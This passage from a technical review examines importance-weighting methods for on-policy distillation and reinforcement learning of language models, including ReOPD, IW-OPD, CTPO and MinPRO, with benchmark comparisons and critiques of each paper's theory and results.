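where B is the largest possible loss. The first term is the familiar covariate shift. When the weights average 1, the distance in it is the missing weight from the repaired version of Theorem 4. The second term has no counterpart in ALICE's guarantee, which counts the expert's action as correct in every state. It allows for a teacher that gives poor advice in histories it would never have produced itself. Nobody can measure this term without knowing the ideal advice, so Liao and colleagues use the probability of a history under the teacher as a substitute.

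Training on the student's histories would eliminate the first term, and training on the teacher's should keep the second small. Liao and colleagues look for a compromise by minimising a weighted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the training distribution to the two models' distributions. The solution is proportional to

(student's probability)^γ × (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ).

Reweighting the teacher's histories to match this distribution requires the weight r^γ, which is the flattened ratio with α = γ. The weights at each step are divided by their average so that their mean is 1.

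Because the exact weights vary so much, the experiments use a schedule that depends only on depth. The probability of training on step t is proportional to κᵗ, with κ = 0.6. Step 5 receives 13% as much training as step 1, and step 10 receives 1%. In a long recording, the first three steps receive 78% of the training.

Liao and colleagues derive the schedule from the typical ratio. The student usually gives the teacher's recorded actions a lower probability than the teacher does, so the typical ratio shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. But the exact weight averages 1 at every depth. In the two-token example, the typical ratio is 0.026 after 100 tokens, yet that position should receive the same total weight as the first. The correction changes the relative weight of histories at the same depth, whereas the schedule gives them all the same weight and lowers it as depth increases.

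The schedule is therefore a different rule from the density-ratio correction, not an approximation of it. Liao and colleagues note that normalising the schedule within each step would remove its effect. It concentrates training on steps where the teacher's histories still resemble the student's, but leaves the covariate shift within each step uncorrected. There may be other good reasons to use the schedule, but it can't be justified as a density-ratio correction.

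The schedule worked well in their experiments, which used models from the Qwen3 family. The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, where the models could run Python, or on seven search benchmarks:

| Task | Teacher | Student | On-policy distillation | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B | 4B | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 4B | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 4B | 51.1 | 52.5 |
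| Mathematics | 30B | 8B | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | 4B | 4B | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | 8B | 4B | 39.1 | 39.0 |

B stands for billions of parameters. Cloning the teacher's recordings reached only 46.1 and 45.0 in the first two settings. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because cloning also uses a different loss and never trains on tokens the student generated.

Using recordings left over from the teacher's own training, ReOPD was at least four times faster per rollout than on-policy distillation. It was still more than twice as fast if the teacher had to produce the recordings specially. ReOPD made no tool calls while the student trained. One student trained on both tasks together also did about as well under either method, scoring 55.3 in mathematics with ReOPD and 55.4 with on-policy distillation, and 41.0 in search with both.

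Liao and colleagues attribute the mathematics gains to the teacher's unreliability on the student's histories, and argue that the gains are largest when the two models are far apart. The results only partly fit this. With the 4B student, the strongest teacher brought the smallest gain, 1.4 points. Half of the largest gain came from one benchmark, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Better evidence for their explanation is that histories from a stronger model than the teacher made the student worse, although one might expect them to contain fewer mistakes.

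They also found that a moderate decay did better than training equally on all steps. They report no test of the exact weight, so the experiments support training on early steps but don't show whether the density ratio would help.

### IW-OPD

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also favours early tokens, but starts from the student's text. Its method, Importance-Weighted On-Policy Distillation (IW-OPD), weights each prefix by the inverse ratio, the teacher's probability divided by the student's, raised to a power α. This moves the training distribution towards the teacher's and away from the states that the student visits, whereas covariate-shift correction moves it towards those states.

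IW-OPD's theory is similar to ReOPD's. It assumes that one round of training can move the student only a limited distance. The distribution within that distance that is closest to the teacher's is again a product of powers of the student's and teacher's probabilities. Applying ReOPD's exact weight with γ = 0.9 to teacher text would give the same target as applying IW-OPD's weight with α = 0.1 to student text.

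Two experiments motivate the method. In one, a student trained on only the first 30% of each response did about as well as one trained on whole responses, while a student trained on only the last 30% learned almost nothing. In the other, the teacher completed responses that the student had begun, and its accuracy fell quickly towards the student's as the student's part grew longer.

In the second result, accuracy would fall even if the teacher's advice were perfect, so the decline need not mean, as the paper suggests, that the advice becomes unreliable. Having the student write the first k tokens and the teacher write the rest gives the policy πₖ from the proof of the performance difference lemma, so the decline in accuracy as k grows measures the damage done by the student's earlier mistakes. The comparison of the first and last 30% is stronger evidence for favouring early tokens, although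 it doesn't show why they matter more.

Weighting directly by the inverse ratio raised to the power α substantially harmed training at α = 1 and 0.1, and roughly matched on-policy distillation without weights at α = 0.01 and 0.001. Responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long. In the two-token example, the inverse weights for 10,000 tokens written by the student have an effective sample size of about 0.005% with α = 0.1, 90% with α = 0.01 and 99.9% with α = 0.001, so an exponent small enough to keep training stable leaves the weights almost equal.

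The practical version replaces the ratio with a running total of disagreement. Let Aₖ be the logarithm of the teacher's probability for token k minus the logarithm of the student's. The weight of token t is

1 + 0.5 × [1 − (Σ of |Aₖ| over tokens before t) / (Σ of |Aₖ| over the response up to its last token)].

The weight starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 by the end of the response, dropping fastest where the teacher's and student's probabilities differ most. Because it uses absolute values, a token that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does lowers the later weights just as much as one it gives a lower probability. In the true ratio, the effects of these tokens would partly cancel. The paper's limitations section says that the weight is not an exact density-ratio correction.

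An ablation compares the options on AIME 2025:

| Weighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard on-policy distillation) | 43.3 |
| Inverse ratio alone | 42.1 |
| Inverse ratio blended with the standard loss | 43.9 |
| Linear decay with position | 44.1 |
| Hand-designed schedule | 44.8 |
| Running disagreement alone | 46.2 |
| Running disagreement blended with the standard loss | 48.9 |

These figures don't fit the paper's main results. The ablation is labeled as using a student with 0.6 billion parameters, but in the main tables that student reaches only 17 to 19 on the same benchmark after distillation. The ablation scores are closer to those of the 4B student with the 30B teacher, which scored 42.4 without weights and 49.3 with them after ten training steps. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but it is unclear which student it applies to.

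The main results show smaller gains. With the 30B teacher, the 4B student averaged 57.1 across five mathematics and coding benchmarks with the weights and 55.3 without them. The smaller students gained 0.9 and 1.4 points with the same teacher. The 6.9-point improvement on AIME 2025 reported in the abstract comes from the tenth training step, and it had shrunk to 1.7 points by the end of training. The weights seem to speed up learning more than they improve the final student.

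### Sampling between the student and the teacher

Chen and colleagues change who writes the text instead of weighting it afterwards. For each next token, they combine the two models' probabilities as

(student's probability)^0.8 × (teacher's probability)^0.2,

rescaled to add up to 1. Generating text this way would mean running both models at every token, so they train a third model to imitate the combination and let that model write. The student then learns the teacher's probabilities on this text.

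Because the third model now generates the text, an exact correction would again need the ratio between the student's and the third model's probabilities for the whole prefix. Chen and colleagues use only the ratio for the preceding token, and clip it. The full ratio would, on average, turn the objective back into ordinary on-policy distillation, so any benefit of their method beyond lower noise has to come from leaving some of the shift uncorrected.

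On eight mathematics benchmarks, the 4B student averaged 35.4% with the new method and 28.5% with ordinary on-policy distillation. The 1.7B student gained only 1.5 points. Many answers from ordinary distillation reached the length limit, often because the student repeated itself. The new method shortened the 4B student's answers by 41% on average, which saved generation time, so training took only about 13% longer despite the extra model. Giving ordinary distillation two updates per round instead of one hardly changed its accuracy.

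The experiment shows that the student's own distribution is not always the best one to train on. The result is consistent with teachers giving poor guidance on unusual prefixes. A simpler possible explanation is that a student that gets stuck repeating itself fills its training data with thousands of nearly identical prefixes, and a little help from the teacher can prevent the repetition.

### Prefix ratios in reinforcement learning

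Reinforcement learning uses the same ratio to compare two versions of one model. Generating text is slow, so engineers produce a large batch with the current version and use it for several updates. By the later updates, the text comes from an old version of the model, and the prefix ratio is the new version's probability of the prefix divided by the old version's.

These ratios vary much less than those between a student and a teacher, at least at first. Suppose the old version gives the common token a probability of 0.9 and the new version gives it 0.89. The gap is a tenth as large as before, and the variance per token is about a hundredth as large. After 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size is still 33% of the actual sample size.

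Most methods, however, don't use the prefix ratio. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and makes the tokens of the better ones more likely. It weights each token by that token's ratio alone. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weighting is biased because it ignores how likely the new version is to reach the prefix. Multiplying the ratios of the whole response removes the bias but adds unnecessary variance. A variant called GSPO takes the geometric mean of all the ratios in a response, which keeps the weights near 1 but is also biased.

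Their own choice is the cumulative ratio, the product up to and including the current token. (In distillation the product stops one token earlier, because the teacher's advice covers every possible next token and doesn't depend on which one the old text contains.) The proof is short. Given the text up to token t, the ratios of all later tokens multiply to 1 on average. They therefore add nothing to the correction for token t except noise. If the ratios are independent and each has variance v, the cumulative ratio has variance

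(1 + v)ᵗ − 1,

and the product over all T tokens has variance (1 + v)ᵀ − 1. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.89, the effective sample size at token 1,000 of an 8,000-token response is 33% with the cumulative ratio and 0.014% with the full product.

A fixed clipping threshold suits this ratio badly because the standard deviation of its logarithm grows with the square root of the token's position t. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, clipping affected almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore scale the logarithms of the limits in proportion to √t. Their limits are 0.78 and 1.65 at token 100, and about 0.11 and 88 at token 8,000. They call the complete method CTPO (Cumulative Token Policy Optimization).

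On four mathematics benchmarks, a 4B model averaged 51.4 with CTPO, 47.7 with GSPO and 43.2 with GRPO. For a 14B model, the averages were 58.8, 55.5 and 54.6. With the cumulative ratio and fixed clipping, the 14B model averaged only 55.7, about the same as with GSPO. The wider limits accounted for nearly all of the remaining gain, mostly on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 55.5 to 65.0.

The proof also doesn't quite cover the experiments. It assumes a separate measure of how good each token is under the new version, but in the experiments every token in a response receives the same score, which depends partly on what the old version wrote after that token.

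Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the same exact correction but find that it works poorly on old text. They trained an 8B model on responses that were at least 64 updates old and could be over 20,000 tokens long. With fixed clipping limits, different ways of summarising the ratios gave these averages on seven benchmarks:

| Summary of the ratios | Average accuracy |
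|---|---|
| Product up to the current token | 52.7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 54.0 |
| Current token only | 56.6 |
| Geometric mean | 57.3 |
| Smallest earlier ratio × current ratio | 58.3 |

The exact correction scored lowest and MinPRO scored highest. MinPRO keeps only the smallest earlier ratio, so a single token that has become very unlikely reduces the weight of everything after it, but small differences over thousands of tokens don't accumulate. With fresher text, the choice of method mattered much less, and the five algorithms Lei and colleagues compared scored between 57.8 and 59.3.

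The two sets of results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues used shorter responses and widened the clipping limits for later tokens. Without the wider limits, their exact ratio had hardly any advantage either. Neither experiment shows an unmodified product clearly beating simpler ratios.

Tian and colleagues show most directly that ignoring the prefix can be harmful. They reused each batch of text for 1,024 updates, where GRPO typically uses about four. With loose clipping, training went well at first and then collapsed. The collapse began in low-scoring responses, after a token whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its old value. Excluding the tokens after it from training prevented the collapse, while excluding only the token itself did not. The later tokens had ordinary ratios, but the new model would almost never reach their prefixes, and a ratio for the current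 token alone can't reflect that.

To address this, μ-GRPO discards the whole response once such a token appears in it, which amounts to setting a tiny prefix ratio to zero in low-scoring responses. It matched or exceeded standard GRPO on four of five models, scored 48.2 against GRPO's 50.3 on the fifth, and shortened training by a factor of 1.53 on average. In a coding test, it reached 38.6% in less than half the time GRPO took to reach 39.3%. Generating all the text at the start gave worse results than generating it in four stages, so some fresh text was still necessary.

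These methods learn from rewards, but distillation could reuse student text in the same way. The teacher doesn't change during training, so engineers could store its probabilities with the text and weight each prefix by the ratio of its probability under the new student to its probability under the old one. That ratio starts at 1 and drifts gradually, whereas the student-to-teacher probability ratio can be unusable from the first update.
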